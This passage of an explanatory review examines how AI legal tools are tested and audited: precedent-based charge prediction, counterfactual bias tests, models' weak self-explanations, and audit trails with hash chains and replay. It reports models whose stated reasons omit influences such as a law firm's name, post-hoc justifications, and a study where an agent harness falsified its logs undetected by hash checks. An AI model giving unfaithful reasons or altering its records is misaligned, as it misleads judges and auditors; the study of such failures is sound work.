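One version of the system chose the right charge in 89.7 per cent of 1,000 cases, which covered 190 charges. Its language model scored 82.5 per cent alone and 89.4 per cent when given five precedents with only their facts and results. With a different language model, the three figures were 89.8, 74.5 and 88.5 per cent. Ordinary precedents therefore account for most of the improvement in accuracy. The extra charges, worked reasoning and web searches together added only 0.3 percentage points with the first model and 1.3 with the second, though they may have made the answers easier to examine.

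The worked examples are also weaker evidence than they look. A language model wrote them in advance, after the researchers told it which charge was correct. They are arguments for a known answer, not records of how the court or any model reached it. A simple check would be to tell the language model that a wrong charge was correct and ask for the same kind of explanation. If lawyers found the result just as convincing, the explanations would be of little help in spotting a mistake.

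A contrastive explanation can also mislead if its list of alternatives is incomplete. If the right charge is missing, the model may give excellent reasons for rejecting the other charges and still choose the wrong one. GLARE's first step reduces this risk by adding charges that are easy to confuse with the model's first choice. The list of rejected charges may be the most useful part of the output for a judge, because it is easy to see when a charge is missing.

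### Are arguments a better explanation for lawyers?

Prajescu and Confalonieri hold that explanations built from arguments suit law better than the alternatives. They argue that readers have to work out the rule from past cases themselves, and that rules fail when a case falls outside them. Arguments can express exceptions and conflicts between values, and either party can challenge them. The open version of the trade-secret dispute supports this view, because the rival's lawyer can contest the assumption that an agreement outweighs reverse engineering but has no reasoning to answer in a score of 0.60.

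A diagram of arguments can mislead if it is built or read wrongly, as one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's examples shows. A driver with a green light has hit a pedestrian who crossed on red, and a graph records which arguments attack which. They conclude that the pedestrian wins because that side has five compatible arguments and the driver has four. However, the standard method they apply looks for sets of compatible arguments that answer every attack on them and cannot be enlarged without breaking these conditions, rather than counting arguments. Two sets in this graph qualify. In one, the driver was distracted and is at fault. In the other, he reacted as well as he could, and the claim that he is at fault fails. The graph therefore leaves the result open until the court decides whether he was distracted. A good counterfactual explanation would have said that the result depends on this finding,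 but their conclusion leaves it out.

Factor-based arguments also require somebody to identify the factors. Experts compiled CATO's list for one area of American law, and other areas would need their own lists. Language models can now do some of the labelling. In Zhang and Ashley's work, a human reviewer agreed with the models' labels on 217 of 220 passages. Of these passages, 208 were two to four sentences that a language model had written to illustrate a particular factor, and the other twelve were controls that contained no factor. In a court file, the evidence for a single factor may be spread over many documents, and the parties may dispute it.

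The models usually treat the listed factors as independent, which can go wrong when one fact changes the meaning of another. CATO has a factor for a signed non-disclosure agreement and a separate one for an agreement that does not specify what is confidential. The second may deprive the first of most of its value, but the a fortiori rule counts one factor for each side. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that the independence assumption may not always hold, and that it makes their method less suitable for models in which features interact, as they do in neural networks.

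The most serious limitation is that the model may not have used the argument. Prakken and Ratsma state that their method has no access to the model and shows how a prediction can be justified, not how the model reached it. Zhang and Ashley suggest that suppressing the internal feature linked to a factor and seeing whether the output changes could partly close this gap, but they have not yet tried it.

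The classifier in the table shows that a sound argument can mislead. A search limited to legal factors would report that the owner would have lost if the rival had signed no agreement and the product had been open to reverse engineering. This is right about the law, because P2 forces that result, and right about the classifier, whose score falls to 0.42. A judge who checked the explanation against both would find no fault. But changing only the law firm on the file lowers the score further, to 0.38. No search through CATO's 26 factors could find that change, because the identity of a party's lawyers is not one of them.

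## Can changing the facts reveal influences that the stated reasons omit?

An auditor can change the law firm's name and rerun the file without access to the model's internal settings, so she can run the same test on the classifier and on a commercial language model that drafts a recommendation with reasons. She can also read the language model's drafts to see whether any of them mentions the firm.

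### Setting up the test

In a counterfactual test, the experimenter changes one fact or source, keeps the rest of the file fixed, and observes whether the output changes. It helps to vary one thing that should matter in law and one that should not. In the trade-secret dispute, the legal change could turn the facts into those of P2, which the owner lost, and the irrelevant change could replace the owner's law firm. Combining the two gives four versions of the file. Suppose a drafting tool processes each version 25 times and recommends the owner this often:

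| | Original law firm | Another law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts (P1 favours the owner) | 24 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Facts of P2 (P2 favours the rival) | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Changing the legally relevant facts lowers the owner's success rate from 84 to 18 per cent, so the tool responds to the law. Changing the firm's name lowers it from 64 to 38 per cent. If all 100 drafts discuss the precedents and none mentions the firm, the stated reasons omit something that affected the results. Changing the facts is a necessary part of the test because a tool that recommended the owner every time would show no effect of the firm's name and might look unbiased.

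Each version needs repeated runs because the tool's output is partly random. If a tool recommends the owner 80 per cent of the time whichever firm is on the file, one run of each version will give different recommendations 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Even with 25 runs of each version, chance could explain a gap of up to about 22 percentage points between the two recommendation rates.

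Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also alter a model's verdict. Sadhu and colleagues asked five models whether the facts of human rights cases violated the right to private and family life. When they reworded the question in this way, the verdict changed in 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they asked about the ban on torture and inhuman treatment instead, it changed in 31.0 to 58.6 per cent. An auditor who measured only the effect of changing the legal question would overestimate how much the models respond to the law.

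### Judges, students and GPT-4o

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of people and a model on such a test. It repeats an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. Participants acted as appeal judges in a war crimes case closely based on the trial of a Yugoslav army chief. They had to decide whether to uphold the defendant's conviction for aiding another army's crimes. The legal question was whether a conviction required him to have directed his help specifically at those crimes.

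Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received a real precedent under which specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and others received one under which it was required, which supported reversal. The defendant either deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Posner and Saran gave these materials to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ran each of the four combinations 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report.

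| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversal | sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversal | unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98 per cent of runs when precedent supported it and in 76 per cent when precedent supported reversal, a statistically significant difference. It therefore responded to precedent, but still upheld most convictions that the precedent counted against. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, perhaps because most real appeals fail. (The precedents were persuasive and not binding, so upholding was not necessarily a legal error.)

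The defendant's character had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4o, which upheld 90 per cent of the sympathetic man's convictions and 84 per cent of the other man's. But 50 runs for each man are too few to rule out an effect. The true gap could be anywhere from about 7 points in the sympathetic man's favour to about 19 points against him.

The judges upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction 93 per cent of the time and the sympathetic man's 56 per cent. Almost all of this difference comes from the cases where precedent supported conviction. With only 31 judges across the four combinations of defendant and precedent, a few different decisions could change these results. The small numbers may also explain why the judges upheld more convictions when precedent supported reversal.

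All participants also explained their decisions in a paragraph. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations and the statute in 76 per cent, compared with 61 and 34 per cent for the judges. No explanation by a judge, a student or GPT-4o mentioned sympathy. Sympathy appears to have affected the judges' decisions, but only the comparison between the two defendants revealed this. The experiment can't show whether the judges were aware of this influence. In three cases, a judge's explanation supported the opposite decision, and Spamann and Klöhn treated these as slips and corrected the data.

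### Changing the instructions or the model

When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, its explanations were a poor guide to its decisions. Many explanations discussed the defendant's character, but the results for the two defendants still did not differ significantly. The effect of precedent disappeared, although 89 per cent of the explanations still cited precedent.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar rather than a judge, the defendant's character did have a significant effect, which the explanations again did not mention. According to the paper, the model agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. The judges did the reverse, though the paper presents the two results as similar. Whichever way the effect ran, testing a system in one role does not establish how it behaves in another.

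Posner and Saran also repeated the original experiment 14 times, using six other models and different levels of randomness. In 12 repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1. Sympathy had a significant effect in four of the 14, and in one of those it worked against the sympathetic defendant.

All four came from models that received the full documents. GPT-4o could not process the trial judgment, which was about 229,000 tokens long, so it worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed subtle signs of the defendant's character. This is doubtful, because they also say these signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Differences between the models could explain the result equally well.

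The study covers one unusual case and models that are old by the end of 2026. Its 100 GPT-4o runs all come from one model, so they cannot be treated like 100 independent judges. Posner and Saran gave each run a seed, a number meant to make the model's random choices repeatable. When they later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, 24 decisions changed, although the effects of precedent and sympathy did not change significantly.

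### A routine case

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tests GPT-5 on a case about a car accident. An injured passenger was entitled to $750,000 for pain and suffering under Nebraska law, but Kansas law limited the amount to $250,000. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court had to apply the law of the state most closely connected with the case, which the experiment took to be the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann had already given the case to 61 federal judges, varying the court, the accident's location and which party was more sympathetic.

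GPT-5 chose the legally expected state in all 200 runs, and the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. But the judges applied the Kansas limit in only 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suspect the judges disliked a rule that left a badly injured person without full compensation. They also acknowledge that the South Dakota test gives judges discretion, so some of these decisions may not have been errors.

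GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it could apply these rules, but weaker evidence that irrelevant facts never influence it. A slight preference for one party may not change the outcome when the law is clear, but it may decide a close case. An auditor should therefore include files on which the system's recommendation already varies, as Yao and colleagues did when they tested the influence of past decisions.

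### When a decisive fact changes

A system can also fail by not responding to a fact that should change the result. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, tested this on Chinese criminal cases. Their legal collaborators took 500 cases and changed one decisive fact in each, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money involved. The researchers then calculated:

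consistency rate = cases in which the cited article, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction / all edited cases

The researchers compared versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at different stages of training. A larger model first wrote worked examples that moved from the facts to the statute, the charge and the sentence. The small model learned from these examples, then received further training that rewarded correct results, complete reasoning and agreement between the steps.

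| Version of the model | Consistency rate |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.43 |
| After the worked examples | 0.61 |
| After the examples and further training | 0.83 |
| After both stages, with examples written from the answer backwards | 0.60 |

The larger model had access to the correct judgment when it wrote the examples. Without an instruction to reason forwards, it tended to start from that judgment and justify it, and the small model trained on those examples responded less well to changed facts. Even the best version failed to respond correctly in about 85 of the 500 cases.

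Kang and colleagues take the score of 0.83 as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The test shows only that the output responds to decisive facts, which could happen whether or not the reasoning affects the prediction. The score may also be inflated, because a change in any one of three outputs can count as a success. If the predicted sentence varies by chance, it will sometimes move in the expected direction. Running the unedited cases twice would show how often that happens. Changing an irrelevant fact in the same cases would show whether the model also responds to facts it should ignore.

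### Testing irrelevant traits on a large scale

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used 1,100 Chinese criminal case documents to create 177,100 versions of the facts. They varied 65 characteristics, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the sex of the defence lawyer, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases in which a characteristic could be legally relevant, as the defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case. Sixteen language models then predicted sentences.

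Hu and colleagues found that, with randomness set to its minimum, changing a characteristic altered the output for an average of over 15 per cent of documents, a figure they also give as around 18 per cent. Some of these changes may be noise, since models can give different answers to identical questions even at this setting. They therefore also checked whether each characteristic consistently lengthened or shortened the sentence across versions of the same documents.

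The researchers made 96 such comparisons per model. At a significance threshold of 0.1, about ten of them would look significant by chance, so the researchers calculated whether each model had more significant results than expected by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models tested at the minimum setting had more. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age had one in only one model. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, as earlier research had found in human decisions.

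Models whose predictions were closer to the real sentences tended to show more bias, perhaps because they had learned the courts' own patterns. More randomness produced fewer significant biases but more inconsistent sentences. So an auditor should not treat a drop in measured bias as an improvement if the system has also become more random.

The study does not establish how much bias a lawyer would encounter in current tools. A statistically significant effect can be small. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not write out reasoning before answering, and on average their predictions differed from the real sentences by more than five years. The level of the court, one of the characteristics with the most significant effects, may also be relevant to a prediction, because higher courts usually handle more serious cases and a model might infer from a higher court that the crime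 was worse.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A judge can ask a chatbot what would have changed its recommendation and get an immediate answer, but someone still has to test that answer by changing the facts in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simple predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could ask every model about every combination. They therefore knew which changes would alter a model's answer and which of those changes was smallest.

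When asked for a change that would produce a different answer, the models usually gave one that worked, in 97 per cent of income cases on average, but the changes were far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest value of every feature in 46 per cent of cases: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A similar answer in a legal case would be that the rival would have won if the owner had taken no security measures, signed no agreement and told everyone the secret. Even if true, that would not help the rival decide which fact to contest.

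When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the share of successful answers in the income cases fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15 per cent of the time. In a separate test, o3 compared distances without a mistake, so difficulty in measuring the size of a change does not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of one model's reasoning and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

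*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found similar weaknesses in seven models on six datasets. In one example, a model had to rewrite an arithmetic problem so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to its new problem was 22. None of the tasks involved law, and newer models may do better, but a legal file contains far more facts that could change, which makes it harder to find the smallest change that would alter the outcome.

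### Can a reader predict the next answer?

The simulation test measures whether an explanation helps somebody predict what a system will do with a different question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran it in two phases. A reader first saw a passage, a question, the model's answer and a new question about the same passage, and predicted the model's answer to the new question. The reader then made the prediction again with an explanation of the original answer. The measure is:

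gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The reader was another AI model, GPT-5-mini, and the test used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some explanations named the sentence or word that most affected the answer, which a program found by altering parts of the passage. Others gave the answering model's own reasoning or its later justification. The table shows the gains in percentage points for three small open models.

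| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text reworded by an AI model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting one influential sentence helped the reader predict a model's answers much more than a fluent justification did. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning apparently contained information about the passage that helped the reader predict any of the models' answers.

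A legal explanation could score well for the same reason. A clear account of P1 and P2 would help a reader predict the drafting tool's recommendation in most trade-secret cases, because the tool usually follows the law. But the reader would be wrong whenever a change of law firm changed the recommendation. A simulation test for a legal tool should therefore include new cases that differ only in an irrelevant fact. It should also use lawyers as readers, because Hong and Roth leave open how closely an AI reader's predictions match a person's.

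### Influences that the tests miss

An auditor can find an influence only if she varies a fact that reveals it. Klerman and Spamann were testing for sympathy and found signs of a dislike of damage limits, but only because they had also varied where the accident happened. Testing every combination of facts is as impractical as testing every combination of precedents, so some influences will go unnoticed.

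The choice of edit also affects the result. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of indicating the same social group. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on which one they used. Replacing a name may not be enough, since dialect and other details can also reveal a person's background. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no differences between demographic groups that its tests were sensitive enough to detect, but warns against treating this as proof of fairness.

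An edit can also make a file contradict itself. If the auditor changes the severity of an injury but leaves the medical report unchanged, the model's answer may reflect the contradiction. If she rewrites the report too, she has changed more than the severity. A lawyer can check that the new file makes sense, but cannot guarantee that the model responds only to the intended change.

Averages can hide effects that cancel out. If a firm's name adds 20 points to the owner's chances in half the files and subtracts 20 in the other half, the average effect is zero. The auditor can avoid this by rerunning a single file many times, but still cannot tell what caused a particular draft. Suppose the owner wins in 80 per cent of runs with the original firm and 60 per cent with another. Then between 20 and 40 of every 80 wins with the original firm depended on its name. More runs would make the percentages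 more precise, but would not show whether the draft on the judge's desk was a win that depended on the name.

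## What should an audit trail record, and what can it prove?

Counterfactual tests measure how a system usually behaves. When a party appeals against a judgment, the appeal court may need to know what happened in that case: which precedents the search found, what the model wrote, and what the judge did with it. Only a record made at the time can show this, and the organisation that keeps the record may have a stake in what it shows.

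### The contents of a useful record

Linna and Linna want a system to record its inputs, outputs and the steps in between, including the prompt, the retrieved documents and the results of any checks the model ran on its own answer. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, add the decisions of the organisation that runs the system, such as who approved a model version, for what use and on what conditions. They write that investigators now often have to piece this together from configuration files and emails.

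For the trade-secret dispute, the record of one recommendation from a drafting tool might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case file and prompt | Third version of the file, the judge's request, the vendor's standing instructions | Did the tool have the right facts and the right task? |
| Model and settings | Exact version, degree of randomness, random seed | Can anybody rerun it? |
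| Search | Wording of the query, date of the database | Could the search have found last week's decisions? |
| Documents | Eight decisions found, first five passed to the model | Did the model receive P2? |
| Tool calls | Citation checker looked up P1 | Which checks ran, and with what result? |
| Intermediate text | Notes the model wrote before the draft | Where did a mistake first appear? |
| Output and warnings | Full draft, with a warning about one citation | Did the judge have notice of a problem? |
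| Human actions | Judge opened the draft at 10:14, changed two sentences, approved it at 10:31 | What did the judge contribute? |

An audit trail can easily omit the rejected documents, but a precedent that never reached the model may leave no trace in the draft. The exact wording of the prompt also matters. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models gave unstable answers about the meaning of legal language even when the researchers kept the question's literal content as constant as they could.

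Logs can easily omit the model version too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that grade answers. It sent requests to "jev-latest" and did not log which version replied in its main runs. A further test on the same day did log the version, and all 2,250 requests went to the same one, so the main runs probably used it too.

The entry showing that the judge had the draft open for 17 minutes does not prove that she read it. The model's recorded notes may not accurately describe how it produced the draft.

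### One entry on appeal

Suppose the judge signs the draft and the owner wins. The judgment relies on P1 and never mentions P2, so the rival appeals, arguing that the judge ignored a binding precedent.

The appeal court can see from the judgment alone that P2 is missing. The log's entry on documents explains the omission by showing that the search ranked P2 sixth of the eight decisions it found, and that the tool passed only the first five to the model. The model may still have learned about P2 in training, but the tool did not give it the text. The log also contains no separate search by the judge.

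This does not decide the appeal, because the court can compare P2 with the new case itself and will find the two distinctions that let the owner win anyway. The entry matters more if the law requires the reasoning to be the judge's own, because it suggests that she relied on the tool's selection. It matters most to an auditor, who can search the logs for other cases in which the tool dropped a binding precedent, since that precedent may have been decisive in some of them.

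The vendor might realise this as well, and quietly change the entry so that the model appears to have received six documents.

### How a hash chain reveals a later change

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two different texts that share a hash. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and starts the chain from the fixed word "GENESIS".

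In a toy version of a hash chain, a number stands for the content of each entry, and the chain starts from 11. We get each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the content number and keeping the last two digits. If the first entry's content number is 42, then 7 × 11 + 42 = 119, so its hash is 19.

| Entry | Content number | Hash as first written | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
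| 1. Search query | 42 | 19 | 19 |
| 2. Documents passed to the model | 58, later changed to 85 | 91 | 18 |
| 3. Judge's approval | 23 | 60 | 49 |

If the vendor changes only the content of entry 2, anyone who recalculates its hash will get 18, while the log still contains 91. If the vendor also replaces the 91 with 18, the mismatch moves to entry 3. If the vendor then recalculates entry 3 as well, the chain is consistent again, but it now ends in 49, so anyone who wrote down the original 60 can tell that something has changed.

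The protection therefore works only if someone outside the vendor's control holds a copy of an earlier hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, in which operators can store the latest hash elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that only such a copy would expose a privileged user who rewrote the entire log. A court could send the latest hash to both parties with the judgment.

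Recalculating the chain does not by itself reveal deletions at the end of the log. If the vendor removes entry 3, the last entry, entries 1 and 2 still match. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculation confirms that nobody has shortened the log, but for the last entries this is true only if the checker knows the final hash or the number of entries. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy tool for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, acknowledges that the tool's check accepts a log with the end cut off.

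### Whether the entries were true when written

A hash chain protects whatever the software first wrote, even if it was false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a coding assistant called aider. Like other agents, aider has a harness, a program that passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. The researchers made the harness falsify its log as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

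Logs can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, another coding program, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the program rejected the reply and prompted for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. A legal research tool with the same fault might not log a reply in which the model requested both P1 and P2, and the log would still look complete.

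Close reading of the log does not reliably reveal such faults. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered copies with the originals. One language model flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs as altered, along with 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, by a majority of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the originals. The researchers chose changes that were hard to spot, so clumsier falsifications would probably be easier to catch.

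Comparing the log with a second record worked far better. The researchers kept their own copy of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and set the comparison rules before the logs existed. The comparison identified 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. All the tasks involved programming, but the method doesn't depend on that. In the trade-secret dispute, the legal database could keep its own list of searches, and the court's document system could record when the judge opened and saved the draft. An appeal court could then compare the vendor's log with two records that the vendor does not control. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for running AI agents, and none kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

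Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that stronger cryptography cannot make up for a missing second record. The argument applies to a court that claims a judge approved every AI draft before it went out. Two courts could have identical logs, each showing three drafts and three approvals. The first issued only those three drafts, but the second also issued a fourth, which nobody approved and the software never logged. The claim is true only of the first court, so examining the log alone cannot confirm it.

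Disproving the claim is easier, because one draft sent without approval is enough, provided the record of approvals is complete. If the records neither confirm nor disprove the claim, Zhao wants the auditor to call it undecidable and name the record that would have settled it. In Zhao's example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one month, the mail server shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three, even though it passes every cryptographic check. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

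Publishing the hashes on a blockchain makes them very hard to alter but does not remove this limit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this method for AI agents and claims only that it can show a record existed and has not changed since.

### Replaying a recommendation

An auditor can also test a log by running the same file again with the recorded version, settings and documents. If the new draft is identical to the old one, the log is probably accurate on those points.

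The first obstacle is deliberate randomness. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then uses a random number generator to pick one. A setting called temperature determines how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely one. At higher temperatures, the auditor can reuse the generator's original seed so that it repeats its sequence of random numbers.

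But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed fixes only how tokens are picked, and their probabilities can still vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. A company that hosts a model processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main reason hosted models vary. When two tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny difference can decide which ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

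*Aynaz* (2026) shows why it matters to control the machine a model runs on. It describes a tool that explains words in documents and runs on the user's own computer. With a fixed seed and the same software build, the tool's 131 answers were identical to the last character in two runs. Another model graded those answers on a server. Its assessments had been identical in three runs under an unchanged server configuration, but when the configuration changed between two runs, 24 of the 131 assessments changed, mostly slightly.

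Exact replay is therefore possible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls it a tractable engineering problem, although the available solutions reduce speed somewhat. A court that wants exact replay would have to demand it from the vendor or run the model itself, and would need access to the version originally used for as long as a party can appeal.

### Different answers to the same legal question

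A replay may differ from the original by a few words or in which party wins. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often the winner changes. They took 500 US federal appeal court decisions in which one judge had dissented. A language model condensed each case into five paragraphs, changing the names and including the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then put each question to each of three models 20 times, at a temperature of 0 and with every other available setting chosen to reduce variation. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party.

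| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Even these figures are on the low side, because a model that favours the other party 2 per cent of the time has only about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. But the models date from 2024, and the researchers chose cases on which judges had disagreed. Models can answer much more consistently in clear cases, as GPT-5 did in the car accident experiment.

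A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed in how much weight they gave the arguments. A judge who received only one of the two would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed. Comparing different models would not reliably expose the problem either, because they were mostly unstable on different questions, with only 24 of the 500 questions producing unstable answers from all three.

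Variation also affects tasks simpler than choosing a winner. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had a model list the legal questions in 50 Italian tax judgments and the authorities cited on each. They ran it twice with the same prompts, model version, temperature and seed. Measured by F1, where 100 means identical lists, the two runs scored 78.3 for the legal questions and 73.2 for the authorities. Two human experts' lists, compared with each other, scored 88.1 and 97.1. For seven of the 63 questions that both runs identified, the runs listed no authority in common. Some of this variation would disappear in practice, because Piccioli and colleagues normally filter out invented references but did not do so here.

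A replay that gives a different result therefore doesn't prove that somebody falsified the log, at least with a hosted model. It does show that the system could have given a different recommendation. If 20 replays favour the owner 14 times and the rival 6 times, the rival can fairly complain that the judge received a single draft and no sign that the tool could have reached the opposite result. The system could have run the file several times at the start and logged the split, which would also have alerted the judge that the case was close. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the model gave an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6 to every verdict that changed between runs.

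A recommendation can be identical on replay and still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 30 questions about contracts, asking each question twelve times. One model gave the same answer all twelve times on 24 questions, but was wrong on three of them. Another was consistent on 25 and wrong on four of those.

Replay is perhaps most useful as the starting point for a counterfactual test. Once the auditor sees from the log that P2 never reached the model, she can add it and see whether the recommendation changes. Without the logged list of documents, she would not know what to add.

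### Who may see the record

Linna and Linna call the audit trail a "discoverable record", meaning one that the parties can obtain and use in court. They argue from procedural fairness that because small changes to a prompt can lead to very different results, the wording a judge or lawyer chooses can affect the case, and the opposing party should be able to challenge it. They compare the choice of a model to an expert witness's choice of a scientific instrument. They also want appeal courts to have access to the record, and judges to tell the parties if an AI draft influenced the judgment. They propose a score for how consistently a system records the required items. They acknowledge that transparency may conflict with confidentiality, but do not work out what should be disclosed and what should stay confidential.

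The hardest conflict is with the secrecy of judicial deliberation. Many legal systems protect judges' notes, drafts and discussions so that judges can try out an idea and drop it. A judge might ask the drafting tool for the best argument for the side she later rules against, and reject it. If the losing side could obtain that exchange, it would quote it on appeal as evidence that she had doubts. Judges who expected this might stop asking such questions, or ask a private chatbot that the court does not log.

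Much of the record reveals nothing about the judge's thinking, though. The model version, the list of documents and the tool's original draft are machine-generated, so a court could disclose them without exposing any deliberation. Her follow-up questions and deletions would expose her deliberation, so a court could keep them sealed unless an appeal court asks for them. The prompt is harder to classify because it is what Linna and Linna most want the parties to see, but it may also reveal what the judge was thinking before she had heard everyone.

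Lawyers' communications with clients and preparations for a case are often privileged. When the owner's lawyer asks a research assistant how to explain away the disclosure to outsiders, the prompt shows where she thinks her case is weak. Linna and Linna's argument covers AI output that somebody uses as evidence or to support a judicial decision, so it doesn't extend to this kind of private research.

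A complete log also copies the case file, including any information about employees, witnesses and customers. Data protection law may require the court to delete this information eventually, but nobody may alter the chain. *aiAuthZ* therefore encrypts the content and calculates the chain from hashes of the content. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted content and logs the erasure, and the chain still passes the check. Nobody can then read the prompt or replay the recommendation.

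In the running example, the file contains the trade secret the parties are fighting over, so anyone who obtains the full log obtains the secret. The vendor may also have secrets, such as its standing instructions to the model. For such material, Ojewale and colleagues suggest sharing only hashes and short summaries. If the vendor later has to produce the instructions, the court can check whether they match the hash from the day of the judgment. But the rival could not tell from a hash whether the instructions were slanted against him.

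The size of the log is a practical problem. If a tool sent a model a document as long as the trial judgment in Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment ten times, it would add about 2.3 million tokens to the log, unless it stored the text once and recorded only the hash each time. No appeal court will read a log that long in full. Ojewale and colleagues give every entry standard labels, such as the model version and event type, so that an auditor can find the few entries that matter.

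### What the law requires systems to log

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the version adopted in 2024, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, and these could include courts. According to Zhao, the logging duty for the uses listed in Annex III, which include certain AI systems for courts, applies from 2 December 2027.

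The Act sets out minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. For a drafting tool in a court, it does not expressly require a list of rejected documents or a record of the judge's changes. Zhao objects more generally that Article 12 requires logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, because an appeal can easily take longer. A court would have to set the period by its own appeal deadlines.

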